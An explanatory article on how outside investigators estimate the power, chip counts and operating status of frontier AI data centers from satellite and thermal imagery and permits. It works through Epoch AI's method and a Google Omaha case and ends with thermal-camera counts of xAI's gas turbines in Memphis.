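# Open-source investigations of frontier AI data centers, 2024 to 2026

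## What outside investigators measure, and who they are

A frontier AI data center is a site where a company trains or runs the largest AI models, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all own such sites or rent capacity in them. No public register lists these sites, and some owners use holding companies to hide their identity for as long as they can. Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that Meta has used the name Wildcat LLC.

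Since 2024 a mixed group of outsiders has tried to fill the gap with open-source evidence, meaning evidence that anyone can obtain or buy: satellite pictures, aerial photographs, drone video, permits and the companies' own statements. They ask whether a site exists and how big it is, whether it is running yet, and when the builders will finish it. These questions are easy to confuse, but an investigator can get the size right and the date badly wrong, so checking one answer does little to verify the others.

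### The parts of a campus

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, describes the standard Nvidia rack in its primer *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, enough to supply about 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

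At that density, fans blowing air through the room can't carry the heat away fast enough. A liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the building. Outdoors, a cooling tower can release the heat by evaporating water. The alternative is an air-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator and draws outside air over its coils, saving most of the water a tower would use.

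Practically all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out again as heat, so a company that wants to run a great many chips needs a great deal of machinery in the open air. That is the main reason these sites are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to what each part looks like from above:

- The data halls are the largest buildings around, usually with flat, pale roofs.
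- Cooling towers stand in clusters, with round fan openings several feet across. Chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of smaller fans on top.
- The substation, which brings grid power down to a usable voltage, is typically a gray slab covered with transformers and steel frames.
- Backup generators are thin rectangles in neat rows along the halls, without fans.
- Gas turbines, where a site has them, are bigger and have cylindrical exhaust stacks.

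Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes data halls from big warehouses by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The two have similar roofs, but a warehouse has only trucks and loading bays around its edges.

The emergency backup generators usually burn diesel. A gigawatt-scale set could emit 100 tons of pollutants within hours, passing the federal annual threshold for major air permits. Some campuses also have their own gas plant, either to supplement the grid or because a grid connection will take years. The industry calls electricity generated at or beside a data center for its own use "behind-the-meter power". Both kinds of generator normally need an air permit, so even secretive builders tend to leave public records. Cleanview's staff found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center.

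Some data centers have less equipment outdoors. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Water-cooled chillers are often indoors too, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Smaller data centers can occupy ordinary city buildings. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even the largest sites from images alone. Epoch AI has had some success, finding Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta site nearby, but its searches still mostly begin with a news story, a company announcement or someone else's database.

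Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made this point in late 2024, arguing that chip type, chip quantity and power consumption are all difficult to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images don't show indoor hardware, but defends them as a way to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Both positions seem right. An image can support an estimate of megawatts fairly directly, but estimating the number of chips always requires a further assumption about what the owner bought.

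Investigators use thermal images to tell whether a finished building is running, because ordinary pictures don't show this. Thermal images are made from infrared radiation and show hot equipment brighter than cold. In this field, "operational" should mean that the chips are installed, powered and usable, which can't be inferred from a complete roof.

### Megawatts of what?

Most estimates are in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle. But a data center has several different power figures.

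**IT power** is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. **Total facility power** adds what cooling, power conversion and lighting need, typically 20 to 50% more. The ratio of the two capacities is the **peak PUE**, or peak power usage effectiveness. Take a site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4:

100 MW × 1.4 = 140 MW of total facility power.

The industry more often quotes plain PUE, which is the *energy* a whole site uses over some period divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Multiplying IT power by Google's published average PUE for 2025, a very low 1.09, will therefore probably underestimate the power a site needs on a hot day.

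A data center also uses less power on average than its capacity, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts average use at 60 to 80% of capacity, so the site in the example would draw 84 to 112 MW on average. Three people could therefore correctly report 100 MW, 140 MW and, from the electricity bill, 90 MW for the same site.

Two more measures describe the outdoor equipment. **Cooling capacity** is the heat, in megawatts, that the cooling machinery can remove. It falls between IT power and total facility power, because power supplies and lights also give off heat, and it is a rough upper limit on the power the computers can draw. **Nameplate capacity** is a turbine's or generator's rated maximum output. A turbine may produce less than that, or nothing. In August 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, an archive of annotated images, estimated that about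 69% of the nameplate capacity of one gas plant at Meta's Prometheus campus was in operation.

Computing capacity has its own unit, the **H100-equivalent** (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit performance. ("8-bit" refers to the short number format that, as far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training uses.) One H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so

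H100e = total peak operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

Nvidia's data sheet gives double that figure, on the assumption that the chip can skip certain zeros, so using the data sheet figure for one chip but not another makes a comparison wrong by a factor of two. Product names can cause a similar error. A "GB200" is a package of two GPUs, but people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs. H100e measures theoretical peak performance, and leaves out memory, networking, and how well the operator uses the machines.

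The "gigawatt" in a headline about a data center can refer to different quantities. If it is total facility power, the computers get about 714 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. If it is IT power, the whole site needs 1.4 GW at the same PUE. If it is the nameplate capacity of nearby turbines, it may include spares. If it is planned capacity, the current capacity could be zero.

The largest capacity figures come from announced plans. Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, counted 59 American data centers that planned to build their own power, with about 90 GW of announced capacity. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that developers had built four over an 18-month period, with a combined 2 GW. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts binding orders for generating equipment, a stage between announcement and construction, and its 2026 total was 75 GW. It describes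 the announcements that other analysts include as "speculative, baseless". All three counts are legitimate, but they measure different things and are easy to confuse because they are all given in gigawatts.

Even a single organisation's figures can differ because they use different measures of power. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The group's methodology page now gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which also includes switches and management computers. The lower figure reflects the change of measure rather than a fall in costs, since the group puts IT power at 1.14 times server power, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion. Both pages give about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The database led with total facility power when it opened, but its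 summary page now ranks sites by IT power, so a campus may seem to have shrunk when only the measure has changed. In late 2026, the 99 sites it covered had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power.

### Who is looking, and who pays

**Epoch AI** publishes its estimates for free and wants the public and governments to have good data on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, most of its large donations come from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave $2.74 million in March 2026 for the data center tracker. Epoch AI says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It discloses conflicts of interest from its paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, mostly on tests of AI models, and from owning some semiconductor and AI stocks.

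**SemiAnalysis** sells the *Datacenter Industry Model*, a workbook with quarterly updates on more than 5,000 facilities. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors buy it to see who is building what and who is late. These clients lose money if the model is wrong, which gives SemiAnalysis a decent incentive to be accurate. But outsiders can't see most of the numbers, so they can't judge their accuracy.

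**SynMax** sells satellite tracking of power projects and data centers, plus a thermal drone visit to a site of the customer's choice for $1,000. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* shows why a customer might pay for a visit. At a campus in Red Oak, Texas, the drone found two finished 52 MW units that were not yet running. It also found another unit running in January 2026, when an industry database still listed it as under construction and due to start five weeks later.

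**Cleanview** is a small Colorado company without outside investors. It sells trackers of planned power projects and data centers to analysts, investors and business development teams, and also publishes investigative reporting. Its staff work largely from permits, securities filings, developers' websites and local news, with some satellite images.

In April 2026, the **Southern Environmental Law Center** (SELC) and the legal group Earthjustice were representing the civil rights organisation NAACP in a suit over xAI's gas turbines (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2026). SELC needs to show that particular turbines ran without a permit, and has no special interest in how many chips they powered. It is funded mostly by donors. Its *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024, lists $49.9 million in contributions out of $58.2 million in revenue, with under 1% from attorney fees.

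**Floodlight** is a nonprofit newsroom that investigates the companies and political interests it sees as stalling climate action. It is funded by donations, names everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year, and says donors have no influence on its coverage. Its reporter Evan Simon got the idea of using a thermal camera from SELC's earlier pictures of xAI's turbines. Simon told Gillies, in *Inside the reporting*, that three outside experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, looked at the drone footage before Floodlight published a count. Other newsrooms contribute in less technical ways; for example, Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from a New York Times story.

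**RAAD** is a Miami company that hires drone pilots. It sells inspections to infrastructure owners and sells investors a monthly index of which AI data centers are finished and giving off heat, according to CoinFund, a venture investor whose jobs board lists the firm. Commercial UAV News, a trade outlet, reports that RAAD's clients also include government agencies. Epoch AI uses RAAD's infrared video, so the two are not always independent sources.

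Investigators can use the same instrument for different purposes. In March 2026, SynMax flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, to judge how far construction had come (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026). Floodlight and The Guardian also flew one there, to examine a fleet of more than 60 generators without permits (Floodlight, *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*). Investigators looking for violations have a motive to count high, but an accused company has every reason to dispute their count, a check that a number in a private workbook doesn't get.

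### What counts as a check

Sometimes a company, its customer, a regulator or a court later releases a figure that outsiders had estimated. Comparing the two numbers tests the estimate only if the outsiders did not use that disclosure, or an earlier statement by the same company, to make it.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch AI judged 110,000 GPUs at an xAI site to be operational, partly because turbines looked connected and partly because of "earlier tweets from Elon Musk". If xAI later confirmed the 110,000 figure, that would be a weak check on Epoch AI's estimate, because it would mostly show that the company agrees with Musk. Confirmation that the site was running would be a better check, because the turbines were separate evidence for that claim.

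Reasoning within a single dataset can also be circular. Epoch AI's figures for how many chips xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so they can't be used to work out which chips are in those data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of its chip ownership data. Its method for estimating power from cooling equipment comes within about a quarter of the reference values, but Epoch AI had adjusted the method using those same values, so the result mostly shows how well the method fits them, not how well it would work on other sites. Investigators who agree are not always independent of each other either. The Federation of American Scientists' study finds that Epoch AI's range for one xAI site is in line with the published capacity, but the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and used it for the study.

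Disclosures also differ in how much they can bear. From heaviest to lightest:

1. **A securities filing**, such as the S-1 that a company files with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material misstatement, and lawyers and auditors go through the text first.
2. **A permit or permit application.** The applicant answers to a regulator for it, and the detail is often excellent. But it records what a company may build, which can be more or less than what it does build, and the backup generators in it sometimes cover much less than the site's full load.
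3. **An earnings call.** Executives of a listed company speak to investors on the record, though usually in round numbers, and the law gives them some leeway on forecasts.
4. **A customer's announcement.** A company that rents capacity knows what it has signed for. It may not say how much of that has power yet.
5. **An executive's post** on social media. Posts are often the earliest source and sometimes the only one. They seldom make clear whether a number means chips ordered, installed or running.

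The order holds for statements about what exists. On future dates even a securities filing is only a company's plan.

Ordinary press releases also belong near the bottom, but satellite pictures can be used to check their claims. In October 2024 Khazna, a builder of data centers in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its site at Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025 it reported the "steel structures" complete. The Federation of American Scientists' study compared this with a satellite picture from April 3, which showed the foundations still unfinished, and one from late August, in which the steel was perhaps nearly done. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The April release also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, a date the study's author found much more realistic.

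## How Epoch AI turns a satellite picture into megawatts and chips

Epoch AI publishes its formulas along with its results, so a reader can redo most of the calculations. Its staff locate a site, collect pictures and documents about it, and use the outdoor equipment, mostly for cooling, to estimate the power and computing capacity indoors. They use the fans to estimate heat, the heat to estimate IT power, and the IT power to estimate the number of chips. Each step requires an assumption. The later assumptions, about what a company bought and when, can change the estimate much more than the early ones, which concern machinery with published specifications.

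### Finding a site

Most searches start with a tip. Epoch AI already had OpenAI's Abilene campus on an older list of GPU clusters, and the data company Aterio reported the developer Crusoe's Goodnight campus. Often the tip names only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's staff scanned the county in Google Earth until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. The buildings' designs matched those at an Amazon site the staff had already identified in Indiana.

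This works because big companies reuse their building designs, so each confirmed site makes the same company's next one easier to recognise. It presumably works less well for a company's first site, or for a developer that builds something different for each tenant. When the pictures aren't enough to identify the location, the staff use AI tools to search for documents, and often find a permit with a street address.

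Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and stand near each other, with 10 km as a rule of thumb, even if they don't share a network. An entry can therefore cover one hall or several plots around a town, which affects any ranking of the largest sites. The database mostly covers sites that began operating in 2024 or later. It includes planned sites only if construction has started and Epoch AI thinks they have a significant chance of completion, so its projections seldom reach more than two or three years ahead.

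### Reading the pictures and the paperwork

Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme, provides free images. Each pixel covers ten metres of ground, which is too coarse to show a fan but fine enough to show cleared land, new buildings and finished roofs. A new image arrives about every three days, according to an Epoch AI analysis of construction speeds, but clouds can obscure the ground.

To count fans, Epoch's staff want images with pixels of 30 cm or less. They buy these from commercial operators such as Vantor and Airbus, either from the archive or by paying to have a satellite pointed at the site. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, which explains why the database usually has only a few of each site. It has five of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and two of a similar Google site in Council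 Bluffs, Iowa.

Epoch AI's published method mostly covers calculation, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote its imagery study partly to explain how an analyst reads the picture. The study's author is a trained imagery analyst who had annotated satellite images for Epoch AI's database, so the study is better read as a practitioner's manual than as an outside audit. It sets out the order in which a site normally develops: clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling and substations, and finally commissioning of the equipment. An analyst who knows this order can judge from one picture how far along a site is. A picture taken before the roof goes on may also show marks on the foundations where the rows of racks will stand, which the roof hides in later pictures.

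The study also shows how an analyst can estimate a substation's capacity by comparing its size with that of a substation whose capacity is known. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the local utility, had marked two substations on a picture of xAI's Colossus site, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A picture from October 2025 showed another substation about as big as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it also had a capacity of about 150 MW. This matched the utility's own figure, but the utility had announced that figure in May 2025, five months before the picture, so the match illustrates the method but is weak evidence that it works. The study acknowledges that the method is approximate, since the "150 MW" substation actually supplied 142 MW, a difference that no picture could show.

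Epoch AI uses documents and drone video to find details that satellite images don't show. An air permit lists the backup generators and their sizes, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For one site, Epoch AI found a seven-phase construction plan in a land-use application to the US Army Corps of Engineers, and the buildings' 75-foot height in a rezoning approval. Company statements sometimes include a chip count or a power figure; Crusoe's 2024 impact report had both for Abilene. Drone video, ordinary or thermal, can show the exact type of cooling equipment and whether it is running.

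Most buildings have no drone video, so Epoch AI estimates when they became operational from smaller signs. At Council Bluffs, Google Earth images showed that the first building had all its generators and cooling towers by the end of August 2024, but construction was still going on and there were almost no cars outside. By February 2025, construction had stopped and there were many cars. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gives the middle of that interval, November 2024, as its best guess. The database lists November 19, but the evidence fits any date over about five months.

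Satellite images can also show when fans are spinning. Many satellites record the colours of a picture a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour and leaves a tinted smear. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the entry for a campus in Inner Mongolia, uses these smears and finished construction to date three buildings, along with parked cars for one of them. In March 2026, one building there had water vapour above some of its cooling towers, while its neighbour had new towers, no vapour and a crane overhead. The staff concluded that the neighbour was not yet at full capacity, and listed it as operational in May.

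Vapour is good evidence that a tower is running, but it doesn't show how hard. In January 2026, vapour was visible from five of the seven towers on each of two buildings at Council Bluffs, and Epoch AI concluded that both buildings were close to full capacity. They may have been, but five of seven is only 71%. Vapour is also far easier to see in cold air, so the same load in July might have produced no visible plume.

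### From fans to megawatts

With the equipment identified and counted, the arithmetic is short:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

**Capacity per cooling unit** is the heat that one tower or chiller can remove, in megawatts. Satellite pictures don't show this directly, so Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for a statistical relationship between capacity and the features a satellite can see: the number of fans, their diameter, and the unit's floor space. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas because towers evaporate water and so remove much more heat than chillers of the same size.

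**Cooling overhead** takes out the heat that comes from equipment other than the computers. It should be above 1 and below the peak PUE.

**Peak PUE** converts IT power to power for the whole site. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. Sources for the higher default include an Uptime Institute industry survey, which found an average PUE of 1.44 at data centers of 30 MW or more, and a SemiAnalysis figure of 1.35 for a typical rented site. With these defaults, 100 MW of IT power means a 120 MW site if Google owns it and a 140 MW site if a smaller developer does.

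If the owner or a supplier has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI can reach IT power from the other direction:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip is each chip's share of the whole server's power, including ordinary processors, memory and networking. The 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers and comes from expert advice and a reference design for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling method but can seldom use it. Where both are available, Epoch AI checks one against the other, and at Abilene it could compare six estimates of the power per building.

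### The Omaha example

Epoch AI illustrates its cooling model with a picture of Google's site in Omaha. The picture shows one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. According to the caption, the model estimates the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, and a state permit for the site confirms this almost exactly.

The permit has no figure in megawatts. It gives the rate at which water circulates through the towers, 144,480 gallons per minute. The cooling industry has a standard conversion for this. Three gallons per minute count as one "cooling-tower ton", an old unit of heat removal equal to 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts:

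144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two numbers differ by less than 1%, which would be a remarkable result for a method that starts with measuring fans from space.

But the permit's total is for twice as many towers. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), which Nebraska's environment department drafted for the operating permit, lists the site under the name Westwood Solutions LLC. It describes 14 towers in two buildings, with two cells in each tower. (A cell is a section of a tower, here with one fan.) Each of the 28 cells circulates 5,160 gallons per minute, and 28 × 5,160 is 144,480. For one building with seven towers, the sum should be:

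14 cells × 5,160 = 72,240 gallons per minute

72,240 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 105.9 MW

So the caption compares the towers of one building with the water of two. Perhaps the model's 210.5 MW was always for both buildings, and only the caption is wrong. The model's figure would then be 7.5 MW per fan, which nearly matches the 7.6 MW implied by the permit. Or perhaps the 210.5 MW is for only the seven towers in the picture. The model's figure would then be 15 MW per fan, about twice what the permit implies.

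An error in the caption seems more likely. A model that doubled the capacity of every tower should have produced some very large errors at other sites. Epoch AI reports none that large among its comparisons, although few of those sites may have towers.

Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, is closer to the lower figure. It lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, or 95 MW of total facility power at the default peak PUE of 1.2. If the staff had used 210.5 MW for one building, its IT power would have been above 175 MW. The tracker Cleanview lists the first building at 87 MW but doesn't specify whether that is IT power or total facility power.

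The backup generators support the same conclusion. The first building has 34 large diesel engines and seven smaller ones, and the NDEE fact sheet gives the fuel energy each can burn in an hour. If they turn about 38% of that energy into electricity, a reasonable figure for big diesels, together they can supply roughly 110 MW. That would be enough for a 95 MW building with a few engines to spare, but far too little for a building with 175 MW of computers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some owners install less backup than their full load, but it doesn't depend on the cooling towers.

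Dividing 105.9 MW of cooling by 79 MW of IT power gives an overhead of 1.34. By definition, this ratio can't exceed the peak PUE of 1.2 if all the cooling is in use. Spare equipment would explain the discrepancy. An operator that wants to be able to service one tower at any time can count on only six of the seven, which remove 91 MW, and 91 ÷ 79 is 1.15, below the peak PUE. This explanation is a guess, but data centers normally have some spare cooling, and a satellite picture doesn't show which towers are spare.

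Even the permit's figure is less certain than the phrase "ground truth" suggests, because it measures water flow rather than heat. The standard conversion assumes that the water cools by 10°F in the tower. A British thermal unit (BTU) is the heat that warms or cools a pound of water by 1°F, so three gallons per minute, or about 1,500 pounds an hour, would carry away about 15,000 BTU an hour. If the water cooled by 15°F, the same flow would carry away 50% more heat.

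Permits also indicate, though ambiguously, what Google may build next at Omaha. The database projects two more buildings, because there is enough cleared land for them, at an assumed 79 MW each. In July 2026 *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a public notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, proposed a permit for 24 more two-cell cooling towers and 76 more emergency generators of the two main types. That is enough generators for about two buildings like the existing ones, but enough towers for more than three. If Google puts all 24 towers on two buildings, they will have far more cooling than the present ones, and the projected 395 MW for the whole site will probably be too low. If some of the towers are for the third building, or for one that isn't yet visible on the ground, the projection may be about right.

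### From megawatts to chips

When nobody has disclosed the hardware, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the power of the site by the power each chip needs:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

Chip power is the AI chip's rated power, which manufacturers usually publish. Server overhead is the ratio of a whole server's power to that of its AI chips. Epoch AI calculates this ratio from data sheets for Nvidia hardware. For other makers' hardware, it multiplies chip power by 1.74, a figure taken from an Nvidia rack that combines server overhead with the 1.14 factor.

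Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a running log of changes, gives enough detail to calculate the power per chip. At the end of October 2026 it put Anthropic's Lake Mariner site at 210 MW of IT power and 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips. That is 1.67 kilowatts per chip, and dividing by 1.74 leaves 0.96 kilowatts for the chip itself. For Meta's site at Aiken, with 129 MW and 58,300 Nvidia B300 chips, the figure is 2.2 kilowatts per chip before that division.

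Multiplying the number of chips by the peak 8-bit speed of each gives the performance of the site, and from that its H100-equivalents. For Omaha in September 2026:

3.93 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 199,000 H100e

These estimates depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI guesses the type from its separate estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. It assigns a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7 chips to a Google building that opens in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 to a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025. The opening date is often itself a guess, based on the cars and roofs in satellite images, and if it is a few months too early, Epoch AI may assign the building the wrong generation of chip.

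The five Omaha buildings show how much rides on this. Epoch AI gives them all the same power, and the computing capacity differs only because of the chips that the dates imply:

| Omaha building | Operational (judged or expected) | IT power | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
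| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The last building has ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same electricity. This may well prove correct, since each generation of chips does more work per watt. But Google could put newer chips in an old building, or older chips in a new one, without having to change anything outside.

Epoch AI's chip estimates can differ even for buildings of the same age and power. It dates the first Council Bluffs building and the second Omaha building to the same day and gives each 79 MW, but it estimates 68,000 H100e at Council Bluffs and 48,000 at Omaha. Google may have equipped the buildings differently, but more likely the two estimates rely on different assumptions about the mix of chips.

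Computing capacity is even harder to estimate in China, because one building may hold chips from several makers. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its entry for Huawei's campus at Wuhu. It had not misread any images, and the estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. But the earlier entry had assumed that every chip was Huawei's Ascend 910C, while the new one had a mix of three Huawei types and a large number of H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The estimated number of chips rose from about 101,000 to 173,000, while the estimated computing capacity fell by almost half, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e.

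Epoch AI sometimes has better evidence than sales data. According to reports, a planned building at Horinger would hold up to 100,000 AI chips from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI chose the version of the 950 that matched the building's expected opening date. It then multiplied the 100,000 by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, to get about 76,000 chips. This method doesn't use the cooling model, but it relies on a local report of the building's capacity and assumes that the building will be as full as its neighbours.

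Epoch AI calculates its cost estimates from IT power, so they add little information beyond the power estimates. It multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. It uses the same rate for all hardware and years because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. The estimate for each 79 MW building at Omaha is therefore $3.0 billion, whether the building opened in 2024 or will open in 2028. These estimates give a sense of scale, but the spending a company later reports could differ because of a discount on chips or a local tax break, even if the estimate of the site's size was right.

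### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI gives several different measures of error for its power estimates. It calls its estimates "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI gives any single estimate of IT power an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

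The two near-perfect matches are weak evidence because there are only two, and if Omaha is one, it depends on a caption that disagrees with the permit and on a conventional figure for how far the water cools. The range of 77 to 118% has a broader basis, but many of the reference values are themselves estimates, so either value could be wrong when they disagree, and both could be wrong in the same direction when they agree.

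Tuning also makes the 77 to 118% range look better than it should, because the staff used the same reference data to adjust the cooling model. The largest error was originally higher, according to a footnote to the method. In its analysis of construction speeds, apparently done before some of that adjustment, Epoch AI put the differences at a factor of 1.5 or less. To measure how well the model predicts, Epoch AI would have to leave some sites out of the tuning and test the model on them, or publish an estimate before the company discloses the real number.

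The possible twofold error arises because a fan removes more heat when it runs faster, and a photograph doesn't show its speed. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, which is plausible because engineers who design for the same purpose are likely to choose similar settings. If the whole industry shifted, say to warmer cooling water, the model could become wrong at many new sites at once. Such a shared error would not cancel out in a national total the way random errors at individual sites partly do.

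The factor of 1.4 is the most useful figure for a site that nobody has checked. If the estimate is 79 MW, there is about a four in five chance that the true value lies between 56 and 111 MW. In a database of nearly a hundred sites, roughly 20 estimates would be off by more than this factor. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption for quantities like these, about one estimate in twenty would be off by more than a factor of 1.7.

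These odds apply only when the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. The cooling-tower formula gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin whose fans belonged to a different kind of cooler, and a standard Amazon building has no obvious fans to count. The odds also cover only power. An estimate in H100-equivalents adds uncertainty about the chips to the error in power, and at Wuhu the chips alone cut the figure by 45%.

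## Counting xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven with thermal cameras

Gas turbines are easier to count than chips because they stand outdoors, their makers publish a rating for each model, and a running turbine's exhaust is hot enough for a thermal camera to detect from an aircraft. Since 2025, environmental lawyers and reporters have used thermal cameras to count the turbines of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and then at the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. (Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and recent sources often call it SpaceXAI.) The Southaven counts can be checked unusually well against a state order of July 2026, which lists every temporary turbine on the site with its rating and arrival date.

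### Memphis: 35 turbines on site, 15 on the application

xAI announced the Memphis project in June 2024. The mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities knew about it beforehand, but several city council members told NPR (2024) that they heard only on the day or the night before. xAI built its own gas main and ran turbines beside the building while it waited for more power from the grid. An early local report, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*, gave the position of the Shelby County Health Department, which handles air permits there. The turbines had no permit and, being temporary, didn't need one.

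The first public counts came to about 18, to judge by SELC's later statement that the number had "nearly doubled" to 35. In January 2025 an xAI affiliate applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. It applied as a "synthetic minor" source, meaning one that accepts limits to keep its pollution under the thresholds for a major source, which has to meet much stricter rules. One threshold is 10 tons a year of any single hazardous pollutant. According to NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter that SELC and Earthjustice sent about the later Southaven plant, the Memphis application put formaldehyde at 9.5 tons:

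9.5 tons ÷ 15 turbines = 0.63 tons each

0.63 tons × 16 turbines = 10.1 tons

So 15 was the most turbines of that kind that could stay under the threshold at that emission rate. A larger number would have had legal consequences, whether or not xAI chose 15 for this reason.

In March 2025, SouthWings flew the photographer Steve Jones over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), and his pictures showed 35 turbines. SELC released them on April 9 in *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025), which put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a public gas plant in nearby Brownsville. SELC and its allies asked the health department to order xAI to stop the turbines and to reject the company's permit application. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* compared the 35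 turbines with the 15 that xAI "has been permitted to operate", but in April the county had not yet granted any permit.

Mayor Paul Young replied in mid-April that only 15 turbines were in use. The technology blog 512 Pixels noticed that this "oddly specific" number matched the number in the permit paperwork. According to Hacksignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution*, Young was repeating what xAI had claimed.

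SELC then got thermal images, which showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. It said the images debunked the claim that xAI was "merely storing" more than half of its turbines. xAI may have run only 15 turbines, as the mayor said, at some other time. But if only 15 were running when the plane passed over, the other 18 hot turbines were off, presumably because they had just stopped. That might be true of one or two turbines, but it is very unlikely for 18.

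xAI's side soon gave a different defence. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a webinar in which Lynn, a consultant working for xAI, said that "temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year" without a permit. This argument works just as well if all 35 turbines are running. The consultant's explanation also didn't dispute that 35 were on site. None of them yet had the catalytic equipment that would cut their nitrogen oxides, the main ingredient of smog, from 9 parts per million to 2. xAI planned to start using it once the permits came through.

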